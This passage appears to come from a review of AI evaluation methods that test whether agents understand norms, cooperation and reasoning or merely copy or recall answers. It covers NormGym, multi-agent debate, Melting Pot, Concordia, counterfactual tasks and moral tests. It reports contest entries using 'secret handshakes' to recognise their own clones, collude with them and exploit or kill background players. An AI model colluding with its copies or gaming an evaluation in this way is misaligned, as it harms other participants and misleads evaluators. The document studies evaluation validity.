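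The door decoy has a different weakness, which is that NormGym tells the newcomer which door to use when testing procedure norms. An agent that uses its assigned door while everybody else uses another may just be following instructions, so its choice doesn't show that it has worked out that the shared door is optional.

The model's stated belief about the norm is better evidence, because nothing would lead a pure copier to leave the decoy out of it. But models' stated beliefs included spurious rules even without a decoy. When Li and colleagues broke Claude Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% were spurious. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added an exit route and some no-go areas that were not part of the norm. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 34% of the rules were correct or partly correct. Extra rules like these do not lower joint success unless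 they stop the agent from reaching its goals.

The selection of norms also limits the claim. One model took the decoy test, on the eight norms (16%) where it had done best. None of these were coordination norms, on which it scored only 20.8% in the café. Imitation might explain more of its successes on norms it had only partly mastered.

Choosing norms on which the model scored perfectly also makes some decline likely, even if the decoy has no effect. If the model's true success rate on a norm were 90%, it would pass all six episodes 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and could easily miss one when retested. Li and colleagues would need to rerun the same eight norms without decoys to measure how much of the drop on the two door norms came from the pauses.

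### Reading the Room

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used a community of debating models instead of a grid. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice problems. Two copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano were the background agents, and Google's even smaller Gemma 3 4B was the newcomer.

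The community has a hidden norm about how to write. The other agents share their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer gets more questions right when it can see the others' reasoning, so it has an incentive to learn the norm. At the start of a run of 50 questions it mostly observes, and by the end it always takes part.

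A program can check all 48 norms. Some require a particular symbol, phrase or length, such as a lightning-bolt emoji or fewer than 30 words. Others require invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of every message or "drendal" instead of "and".

A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates rarely followed the norms, even when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Its prompt did not mention a hidden norm and only instructed it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage. This may partly explain the poor result, since NormGym told its models that there might be a norm and asked them to infer it.

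Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a part of the harness in which a second model rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match past conversations, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit.
- **Contrastive** looks for differences between the background agents' messages and newcomer messages that met with refusal, then states a rule.
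- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each background agent believes the norm to be, then combines the estimates into a rule.

With no decoys present, Direct Edit did best in this community, at 61.4% on average. Its prompt calls for a message "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", which is an instruction to imitate, and the method involves no step for identifying the norm. This is clear evidence that copying can pass an ordinary norm test.

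Some norms were harder than others, much as one would expect if the modules were reproducing surface patterns. The modules followed norms that needed one local change, such as adding a symbol, 60.8% of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count only 17.2% of the time. Two norms with the same structure could also produce very different results. Direct Edit running on the model Qwen3 8B followed a norm of starting messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same norm with "zorbax", an equally meaningless word, only 1.6% of the time.

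### When individual agents have habits of their own

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual background agents decoy behaviors, such as including a star or the word "side". The decoys came from the same list as the norms, but the community did not enforce them. They measured over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied any decoy, whether or not it also followed the norm.

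The better a combination of module and model followed the norm, the more it copied the decoys. Many combinations copied decoys more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which are designed to take sanctions into account, copied somewhat less. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module correctly identified it, but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements, and gave a purpose for each. In another run, where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module identified "velmish" as required and missed the star.

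These descriptions are strong evidence that the modules did not isolate the norm. The copying rate by itself is harder to interpret. An ordinary answer may contain the word "side" by chance, so the rate needs a comparison with runs in which nobody has that habit. The rate also counts Direct Edit's copying as a failure, although Direct Edit was following its instructions. The Contrastive module's editing prompt specifies plain text with no special characters, which could have suppressed symbol copying for reasons unrelated to sanctions.

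Copying everything may also have been a sensible strategy. A message that contains the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" gets access to the debate, and the three unnecessary additions take almost no effort to include. A newcomer that dropped them one by one to learn which were unnecessary would risk being shut out, and it would have little use for the answer.

But the newcomer could have learned the norm quickly by experimenting. Suppose one of the four markers is the norm and the other three are decoys. The newcomer sends a message with only two of the markers. If the group responds, the norm is one of those two, and if not, it is one of the remaining two. A second message, with one marker from the correct pair, identifies the norm. The modules were not set up to plan such experiments. The newcomer watched and took part on a fixed schedule, and Wynn and colleagues leave newcomers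 that choose when to do each to future work.

The modules also had trouble using evidence that was already in the transcripts. If one background agent uses a star and the other doesn't, but they still talk to each other, the star can't be compulsory. Making this inference requires knowing who wrote what, but the Theory of Mind module received the background agents' messages pooled, without explicit speaker labels. The Contrastive module was told to look for systematic differences between insiders and newcomers, which include the decoys as well as the norm.

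### Copying that carries a cost

Copying may be reasonable when it has little downside, so Wynn and colleagues increased the downside. They capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words, told the newcomer and the modules about the cap, and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing a sentence for every letter of the alphabet, and listing at least twelve numbered steps of reasoning. A newcomer that copied them would have little space left for its answer or for the norm.

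Almost every combination of module and model did much worse, both at answering questions and at following the norm. Scores for Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model for running the modules, fell by more than 50% on both measures with every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying indiscriminately, unlike the children in an experiment they cite, who copied fewer useless actions when copying put them at a disadvantage.

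This is the more demanding of the two decoy designs because copying a sonnet lowers the score. But the lower score is only indirect evidence that the models copied sonnets. Long decoys also fill the transcripts the modules learn from, so the norm would be harder to find even for a module with no tendency to copy. The newcomer's standard prompt already asks for fewer than 200 words, so the length of the decoys may have mattered more than the penalty. Two further runs would separate these explanations, one with the cap and short decoys and another with long decoys and no cap. A direct count of copied sonnets would also help.

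### Why the two results differ

The two papers' results appear to conflict. In NormGym, a model mostly ignored the decoy, while in *Reading the Room* models copied decoys indiscriminately. Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek co-wrote both papers, which define normative competence in nearly the same way, so differing definitions don't explain the conflict. The tests, however, have little in common.

| | NormGym decoy test | Reading the Room |
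|---|---|---|
| Model under test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 4B, with modules running on Qwen3 8B, GPT-5 Nano or Gemma 4 31B |
| Who shows the decoy | Every background agent | Individual background agents |
| Type of decoy | Different from the norm, such as pauses when the norm concerns doors | Often similar to the norm, such as a star when the norm is a lightning bolt |
| Sanction | A red cross on the agent that made the forbidden move | "No response." to a whole message |
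| Measure | Goals completed without violating the norm | Share of interactions that contain any decoy |

The results disagree at least partly because the measures differ, so the same behaviour can pass one test and fail the other. A newcomer that writes both the lightning bolt and the star has followed the norm and would pass by NormGym's standard. A newcomer that pauses after every move on its way to a permitted door passes in NormGym but has over-imitated by the standard of Wynn and colleagues. The results look more alike in the models' stated beliefs, which are the closest thing to a common measure. In both papers, some models identified the norm but also stated rules that did not exist.

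The tasks probably matter too. A red cross marks one move by one agent, but a newcomer who gets "No response." has to guess which feature of the message was missing. The similarity of decoy and norm should also matter, since it is easier to dismiss a pause as irrelevant to a rule about doors than to tell which of two symbols is compulsory. NormGym's decoy is harder in one respect, because every background agent pauses and the newcomer never sees another agent skip the pause without punishment. It can learn that pausing is optional only by moving twice in a row itself and seeing no cross.

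We can't tell whether the models explain the difference, because no model took both decoy tests. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than any model that faced the decoys in the debates, and it may be more selective. In *Reading the Room*, models that followed norms better also copied more, which is a reason to doubt that capability alone solves the problem. But those models were all small or medium-sized, and the trend may not hold for larger ones. The easiest way to find out would be to run GPT-5.6 Sol as a module in the debates and count its pauses in NormGym.

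Neither paper tests a newcomer in a group where most members break the rule and are punished for it, which is the condition that separates the two newcomers in the invented kitchen. This condition would be easy to add to NormGym. In the test episodes, the designers would give most background agents the planner that ignores the norm and leave the red crosses on. A newcomer would then have to walk away from the crowd to follow the norm, so one that copied the majority would fail.

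## Cooperation tests with unfamiliar partners

In NormGym, the group already has a rule and the newcomer has to fit in. But cooperation often requires an agent to do something that nobody else is doing yet. If everybody in an orchard is waiting for somebody else to clean the river that feeds it, a newcomer who copies the others will wait too, and the trees will stop bearing fruit. Some tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners therefore detect agents that copy others, although they were not designed to.

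### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot is a collection of multi-player games from DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with over 80 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and over 250 scenarios. The players are small neural networks rather than language models. They take the pixels of a grid world as input and learn by trial and error, with points as the reward.

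Each scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game, including its map, objects and rules, and the background population is the set of other agents that the designers add to it. Developers can train the agents under test, called focal agents, on the substrate for as long as they like, but these agents never meet the background population before the test. Agents that train only with one another can develop habits that don't work with other agents. Since the focal agents already know the game, a poor score suggests that they have trouble playing with unfamiliar agents.

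The designers need background agents whose behaviour they can predict. They train a network to pursue several simple goals, then write a short script that switches between the goals when certain events occur. One script produces an agent that cleans a river only if other players are cleaning it.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, and the scenario tests whether the focal agents keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join them. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and a focal agent usually has to notice how they behave and adapt. Developers don't know in advance how many focal agents a scenario will contain, so they need a policy that works in both modes. Overfishing, for example, does little damage when one agent does it but depletes the fish when a whole fleet follows the same policy.

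The score is the focal per-capita return. For a scenario with N players, m of them focal, it is

R̄ = (1/m) · (c₁·E[R₁] + c₂·E[R₂] + … + c_N·E[R_N]),

where E[Rᵢ] is the expected total reward of player i, and cᵢ is 1 if that player is focal and 0 if it belongs to the background population. This is simply the average reward of the focal players. If three focal players earn 10, 20 and 30 points, the score is 20, whether the background players earn 50 points each or nothing.

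Agapiou and colleagues left the background players out of the main score because some of the games are zero-sum. In those games, one player's gain is always another's loss, so the total reward of all players is always zero and can't be used to rank anybody. They suggested the background players' average reward as a secondary measure, for example to see whether the focal agents harm others.

### When copying a partner fails

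Clean Up is a game for seven players, who earn a point for each apple they collect. The apples grow in an orchard beside a river that steadily becomes polluted. They grow more slowly as pollution increases, and stop growing above a certain level. Players have to leave the orchard to clean the river, and cleaning earns no points.

In one resident scenario, six focal agents share the game with a single background bot that cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning. If all six focal agents copy the bot, they wait for it to clean while it waits for them, and the apples stop growing. At least two focal agents have to start cleaning without an example to follow before the bot will join them. This is an inference from the bot's rule, not a result that Agapiou and colleagues report.

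The same reasoning applies to other Clean Up scenarios. In the table below, a copier is a focal agent that does whatever the background players are doing at that moment. The last column is again an inference from the rules.

| Background players | What scores well | What copiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Four altruists that spend much of their time cleaning | Eat, and leave the cleaning to them | Clean with them and eat little |
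| Three free riders that never clean | Clean together, then harvest | Wait in the orchard until apples stop growing |
| Four turn-takers that clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 | Clean while they eat | Clean and eat when they do, leaving the river dirty half the time |
| One bot that cleans if at least two others do | Start cleaning, then keep some players at it | Wait for the bot |
| The same kind of bot, but it begins by cleaning | Clean enough to keep the bot going | Join the bot, after which all seven clean and nobody eats |

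Copying fails in these scenarios because the players need to divide the work, but it can succeed in a game where everybody gains from doing the same thing. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant berries of three colours, and the more plants of one colour, the faster berries of that colour ripen. An unripe berry ripens three times as fast in a field of a single colour as in an evenly mixed one. In one visitor scenario, four focal agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, but the twelve background agents plant green.

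The visitors should go along with green. A berry from an evenly mixed field is worth 4/3 points to them on average and a green one only 1, but an all-green field gives them three times as many chances to eat. They therefore earn 3 ÷ (4/3) = 2.25 times as many points there, at least until the ripe berries start to run out. A visitor that copies the locals will find this solution without understanding ripening, so visitor scenarios built around a convention have the same weakness as an ordinary norm test.

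Resident mode is harder for copiers because most of the players they could copy are also copiers, a problem also seen in Rendell and colleagues' tournament. A designer who wants to detect copiers should therefore report resident and visitor scores separately.

Failure in these scenarios doesn't always indicate copying or a lack of skill. One Clean Up scenario puts two focal visitors among five suspicious bots, which don't start cleaning until at least three players are doing so. According to Agapiou and colleagues, two visitors can't get the bots to start, however well they understand the bots' behavior, unless one of the bots happens to clean on its own.

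### How hand-written agents won the 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that attracted over 600 participants. It used four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms, and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In Territory: Rooms, players claim walls and can eliminate one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

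During development, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios. In the final, the organisers ran entries from 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios, for 80 episodes each. Eight teams scored above the best baseline.

The scenarios were not entirely held out. During a ten-day practice phase, teams had received scores on 12 of the 51. They could not see the code for those scenarios or the details of the background agents, but they could still tune their agents by trying changes and checking the scores.

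The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents, and improved the rules by watching where they failed. Some of the rules let focal agents recognise one another. In Territory: Rooms, the focal agents began by turning and firing in a fixed sequence, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a background player. They then tried to shoot background players who came within reach.

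In Clean Up, the winners' agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest became permanent apple pickers. A cleaner could leave for the orchard once it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or had seen enough other players in the water. Another top team used a similar line-up and assigned roles based on how many teammates had arrived.

This secret handshake is a shortcut, though not a form of imitation. It lets agents coordinate with copies of themselves and exploit everyone else without needing the skill of working with strangers. The protocol allowed this by drawing all the focal agents in a scenario from the same entry.

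The line-up in Clean Up also settled who should start cleaning, a problem the programmers had solved for the agents. The public scenarios included bots that clean only when others do, so a team could work out the right response and script it. Trivedi and colleagues describe focal agents that lined up to find their teammates, got a background agent to start cleaning, and then went off to eat apples. An agent can follow such a script without being able to predict what an unfamiliar partner will do.

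High-scoring teams often left the background players worse off. In one recorded episode, two focal agents killed the only background player and then divided the territory between them. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they scored teams only on the focal players' average reward. Teams could therefore score well even when they had hurt everybody else, which is a failure of outcome validity.

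Trivedi and colleagues draw three lessons. The first is that hand-written policies exploited the difference between focal and background agents more than trained policies did. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit this difference, and had not accounted for hand-written ones.

The organisers' second lesson is that they should have ranked teams on each game separately. The top two teams won by excelling at a few games while doing badly at others. This may also have happened because the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than the organisers expected, so they recommend more varied scenarios.

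The last lesson is to use several measures of social welfare. Counting the background players' rewards would have penalised killing them, but focal agents could still use the handshake to recognise and favour their copies. Scenarios with a single focal agent, or with a mix of focal agents from different teams, would remove the handshake.

### Concordia moves the test to language model agents

The organisers announced a successor to test language model agents. It ran from September to November 2024, and the results appeared in December 2025. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. In mixed-motive scenarios, the players' interests overlap but are not identical. Concordia is an open-source program for text simulations. Each agent writes its intended action, and a game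 master determines what happens, sends the agents their observations, and computes their scores.

The contest had five settings:

- **Pub Coordination:** friends choose which pub to go to. They want to be together but have different favourites, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers decide each day whether to strike or to earn their wages. A strike puts pressure on the boss only if enough of them join.
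- **State Formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers on side.
- **Reality Show:** contestants discuss strategy and then play short games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

Every agent ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. Teams submitted only the harness, which could include code for memory, calculations and questions the model should answer before acting. This stopped richer teams from winning with a better model, so differences between entries reflect their harnesses. However, Gemma 2 9B is a small model from 2024 and much stronger models exist now, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

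The 14 held-out scenarios changed the time, the place, the number of players and the background agents, but kept the same five settings as the development phase. Developers therefore knew what types of problem their agents might face, such as haggling, but not which partners they would meet.

Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Averages varied widely between scenarios, approaching 0.9 in one. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent", and most did about the same or significantly worse.

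Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues say the agents may have overfitted, adapting to the public scenarios rather than learning to cooperate in general. This is plausible, but the paper has no side-by-side comparison of the scores. The held-out scenarios may also have been harder, and some were designed to include background agents that offered no opportunity to cooperate.

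After the held-out scenarios, the five best entries and the rational agent played one another. Their partners were built by other teams, which made this final closer to a test with real strangers than playing with copies would be. The entry that came first on the held-out scenarios finished last of the six on Elo ratings, which rank players by whom they outscore, and the winner had previously been fourth. Other ranking methods put the entry that had come first in fourth place.

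The gaps between entries were modest, so some of this reshuffling could be noise. The leader's rating on the held-out scenarios was 111 points above the rational agent's, so on the usual Elo scale it would be expected to outscore the rational agent about 65% of the time. Still, the change in ranking is a reason not to treat cooperation as a single quantity independent of an agent's partners.

Two entries tried versions of the secret handshake again, with less success. One tried to detect its own clones and cooperate with them, and the other changed its strategy depending on whether it found potential colluders. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo rating, below the rational agent in 16th place. They may have done badly because a nine-billion-parameter model is poor at recognising its clones in conversation, or because the entries had other faults, so the result doesn't rule out a handshake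 working in Concordia.

### Would a copier have passed?

Smith and colleagues designed their settings so that a focal agent does well if and only if it can take advantage of opportunities for mutual gain. This is close to a claim of task validity. To support the "only if" half, the organisers would need evidence that agents without the skill do badly, such as low scores from a baseline that copies the other players.

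Neither contest ran such a baseline. In Melting Pot, the baselines were standard learning algorithms, an agent that acts at random, and "exploiters" that train directly on the test scenarios. In Concordia, the only baseline was the rational agent. One Concordia team echoed and modified other players' statements to manipulate them, which involves some copying, but the team's name for its agent doesn't appear in the rankings.

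Simple baselines can score surprisingly well, as do-nothing baselines have in other tests. In one Melting Pot cooking scenario with a skilled partner, the random agent outscored every trained agent because it mostly stayed out of the partner's way. Someone who saw only its score might have thought it was good at cooperating.

The descriptions of the Concordia settings suggest where a copier would succeed. In the pub setting, a visitor who follows most of the others will usually end up with friends, though not necessarily at its favourite pub. In the labour setting, a visitor among strikers can copy them and strike. If most of the workers were copiers, they would probably keep working, because nobody would strike first.

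In haggling, a seller who repeats the buyer's price has agreed to it, so the seller's score would depend on how generous the buyer was. These predictions are based on the rules, and actual scores could differ, especially because a language model has to interpret what "doing the same" means for a character with different aims.

A copying baseline would be easy to build. In Concordia, it could be a harness that prompts the model to identify what most other players last did and do the same. In Melting Pot, a programmer could write it by hand, as the contest winners did with much more complicated policies. The organisers would then compare its scores with those of the entries in each mode. If it scored as well as the best entries when visiting, even high visitor scores would be almost no evidence of cooperative skill.

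### What the demand tags show

An average of 0.426 doesn't show what the agents were bad at. To find out, the Concordia designers gave the settings demand tags for the abilities they thought good performance would require. The eight tags were negotiation, persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation, coordination, hidden information, social networks and convention following. The designers fixed the tags before the contest began, so they couldn't choose them to fit the scores.

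Smith and colleagues then used a statistical model (a regression suited to scores between 0 and 1) to estimate how much the presence of each tag changes the expected score, letting the effect differ between agents. The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by ten to twenty percentage points. Smith and colleagues say they would expect this result if the scenarios test those abilities.

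A negative coefficient shows that agents tended to score lower where the tag was present, after the model accounted for the other tags, but it doesn't show that this was because they lacked the ability. Scenarios that share a tag may share other difficulties. In the paper's list of settings, convention following appears only in Reality Show, and coordination only in the pub setting. Unless the tags also varied between scenarios within a setting, a drop for "convention following" could come from anything else that is hard about Reality Show.

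The scoring scale can also cause a drop. Smith and colleagues measured each score against the theoretical maximum, which may be much easier to approach in some scenarios than in others. Even an ideal negotiator may get only half the maximum if the other side is stubborn. The small model's scores may also have dropped because it sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and scenarios that depend on persuasion may give it more opportunities to fail this way.

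Comparing the agents with people known to have the ability would help separate these explanations. Suppose skilled negotiators average 0.80 without the negotiation tag and 0.75 with it, while the agents average 0.50 and 0.35. The agents' score falls by 0.15 and the negotiators' by 0.05, so about 0.10 of the agents' drop could reflect a lack of skill. If the negotiators' score also fell by 0.15, the tag would mark scenarios where everyone scores lower.

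The tags also don't separate cooperation from copying. An agent that persuades its friends to go to a pub may get the same score as an agent that follows them there, and a regression on the scores counts both as evidence about persuasion.

### Inferring abilities with measurement layouts

Both contests also tried to estimate the abilities of individual agents using measurement layouts, which are models of how an agent's abilities and a task's demands combine to produce success or failure. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced measurement layouts.

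Triangulation uses an agent's results on several tasks to identify why it failed one of them. Suppose an agent fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. It may not understand that hidden objects still exist, it may forget where the reward went, or it may be unable to get round the wall. If it succeeds at other tasks that need equally good memory and navigation, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

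Burden and colleagues demonstrated the method on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents search a 3D arena for a reward. They used 69 tasks and two main abilities, navigation and vision. A distant reward demands more navigation, and a small one demands more vision. In simplified form, leaving out noise and other effects, the layout is

P(success) = σ(navigation ability − navigation demand) × σ(visual ability − visual demand),

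where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the two parts because neither ability can make up for a lack of the other. An agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from being able to walk to it.

For example, suppose an agent's navigation ability exceeds the demand by 2, and its visual ability exactly equals the demand. The navigation and visual parts of its success probability are then 0.88 and 0.50, which multiply to give a 44% chance of success. Perfect navigation would raise this only to 50%. To estimate an agent's abilities, the method starts with almost no assumption about them, then uses Bayes' rule to find the values that best explain which tasks the agent passed and failed.

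The estimates don't depend on how other agents did, unlike those from many methods psychologists use for human tests. This is useful in AI, where the population of systems keeps changing. But the method needs varied tasks and a good account of what each one demands. It also can't measure abilities beyond the range of the tasks. An agent that passed 99% of the Animal-AI tasks got estimates at the top of both scales, which shows only that the tasks were too easy for it.

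In the Melting Pot contest, the layouts gave a more detailed picture than the rankings. The winning team had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma among the eight entries analysed, but did well in visitor scenarios. A team near the bottom of the analysed group had the highest estimated ability in Allelopathic Harvest. Trivedi and colleagues also used the layouts to predict scores withheld from the model. These predictions were better than guessing the agent's average for seven of the eight entries and equally good for the other. This evidence is limited because each entry had 51 results, and the test used only about five at a time.

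In Concordia, the estimates suggested that the best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The layouts predicted withheld scores about as well as ordinary linear regression, and a standard machine-learning method did better than both. For some agents, all three methods did worse than guessing the agent's average score. Smith and colleagues showed ability estimates only for agents whose scores the layout predicted reasonably well.

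Smith and colleagues fixed the demand tags before the contest, but after seeing the results they kept only the tags that went with lower scores, so that every remaining tag would indicate greater difficulty. The layouts therefore can't provide independent evidence that the tags mark difficult abilities. A tag also records only that a scenario calls for persuasion, not how much, whereas the distance to a reward in the Animal-AI tasks shows how much navigation the agent needs.

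Measurement layouts could still help detect copying, because they can include biases as well as abilities. For the Animal-AI agents, Burden and colleagues included a preference for left or right, which helps when the reward is on the preferred side and hurts when it is on the other. A layout could include a tendency to copy in the same way. Before the test, the designers would label each scenario by whether copying the other players earns or loses points. For example, copying earns points when the agent visits players who plant green berries, and loses points when it visits players who do all the cleaning.

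An agent that did well in the first kind of scenario and badly in the second would then get a high estimate for copying, even if its average score was good. The copying baseline would also be useful for checking this method. If an agent that only copies didn't get a high estimate, we shouldn't trust the method's estimates for other agents.

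## Familiar problems changed so that the remembered answer is wrong

The players in Melting Pot and Concordia could copy others in the same game. A language model answering a question alone has nobody to copy, but its training data may have included the question and its answer. A tester can check whether the model is repeating a remembered answer by changing the question slightly so that this answer becomes wrong.

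In an old riddle, a father and his son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. How is this possible? The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the text is changed so that the father survives unhurt and is mentioned as the surgeon, anybody who reads it will answer that the surgeon is the boy's father, while a system that recognises the riddle and repeats its answer will output "mother".

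Pfungst used the same design on Clever Hans. The tester has to know what answer imitation would produce, which is easy here because the original answer to a famous problem is well known.

### Contrast sets and counterfactual tasks

A contrast set is a group of test items made by slightly editing an existing item, usually so that the right answer changes. Gardner and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. They had experts edit items from ten language datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items.

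A counterfactual task changes a rule that applies to every item, rather than the wording of a single item. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the "world", the conditions under which someone does the task. For addition, w includes the number base. Most text assumes base 10, so a model could learn to add in base 10 without learning a method that works in other bases. A counterfactual task keeps f and changes w, so the same general procedure gives different answers.

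With either design, the tester should score each original and its changed version as a pair, counting the pair as right only if both answers are right. A model that always gives the famous answer gets every original right and every changed item wrong, so it averages 50% on single items but gets no pairs right.

### Adding in base 9

Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the second column from the right counts nines instead of tens. When 27 and 62 are added in base 9, the right column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so it becomes 0 with 1 carried. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine, so it becomes 0 with 1 carried too. The answer is 100, whereas in base 10 it would be 89.

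The wrong answers are informative too. The table below works out how a system could arrive at some of them.

| Answer | How a system could get it |
|---|---|
| 100 | Adds correctly in base 9 |
| 89 | Adds in base 10 and ignores the changed rule |
| 108 | Adds in base 10, then converts the sum to base 9 |
| 81 | Converts both numbers to base 10 and adds them correctly, but forgets to convert back |
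| 80 | Adds in base 9 but forgets to carry the 1 from the first column |

Only 89 is the remembered answer, and it isn't a base-9 number, since base 9 has no digit 9. A system that answers 81 or 80 is wrong but has clearly tried to use the new rule. A tester who records only right and wrong can't tell these mistakes from the remembered answer.

A model might also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a comprehension check for each task, which is much easier than the task but has different answers under the old and new rules. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30, so a model that answers 29 is still counting in base 10. If a model passes this check but fails at addition, it is less likely that it failed because it misunderstood the base.

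Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks of this kind and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. In one, the models worked with "ThonPy", an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In another, they judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The models usually beat chance on the changed tasks but did much worse than on the originals, and in some arithmetic tests accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed checks of whether it understood the changed rules, so misunderstanding them can't explain most of its drop in accuracy.

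Some of the drops in accuracy could still occur because the changed problems are harder. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 might be harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, and that base 9 might be harder because its sums tend to be longer. But all the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 only one, so if extra digits were the main problem, base 16 should have been harder. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the models had probably seen much more of them.

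When Wu and colleagues moved from two-digit to four-digit addition, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. They would expect this if the model had memorised part of base-10 addition, since retrieving a stored answer doesn't get much harder when the sum does. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 for two-digit sums but didn't close it in bases 9, 11 and 16.

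Where a model did better on the original tasks, it usually did better on the changed ones too, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of some transferable method. They conclude that a model can both reason and recite. The GPT-4 they tested was the March 2023 version, so their measurement of the gap is out of date. A current agent could also write code to do the sum, so the tester would have to decide beforehand whether that counts as the skill. In a drawing task, for example, Wu and colleagues asked for rotated objects and banned the programming function that rotates them.

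### Word problems and false beliefs

Two other well-known tests from this period changed school mathematics and stories about what people believe.

GSM-Symbolic (Apple, 2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer wrong without changing the method. The researchers also added clauses that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on problems with these clauses.

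The kiwi problem is a weaker test of copying than base-9 arithmetic, because the added clause leaves the right answer unchanged and a model that had memorised the original answer would pass. A model that wrongly subtracts five has also made a fairly natural assumption, since people who write school problems seldom mention a number for no reason.

In 2023, Tomer Ullman altered two stories that psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. In one story, someone reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she has never looked inside. A child who understands false beliefs will predict that she expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 also got this right, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate. He tried only a handful of alterations, so the result showed that the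 model could pass by a shortcut, but not how often it did.

### The facsimile problem

Mathematics has right answers that a program can check. Moral questions are harder to use because people may reasonably disagree about the answer, and because training text is full of moral arguments that a model could reproduce. Haas and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, call the second difficulty the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains it as the lack of any guarantee that the process behind a model's moral output resembles the reasoning the output appears to express.

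Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, or producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them based on morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that it is possible to "perform well but not understand".

Google recommends adversarial tests, which look for cases where an imitator would fail. The questions should be new to the model, and the answer that seems familiar should be wrong. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one such scenario, in which a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. The child would be the son's genetic half-sibling, so the story resembles incest on the surface. But no relatives have sex, and a model that condemns the arrangement as incest has probably matched it to a familiar pattern without noticing this difference.

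*Moral evaluations*, a set of teaching slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a course at Stanford, presents the same scenario as a matched pair. A man doesn't know he is infertile, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everybody knows and consents.

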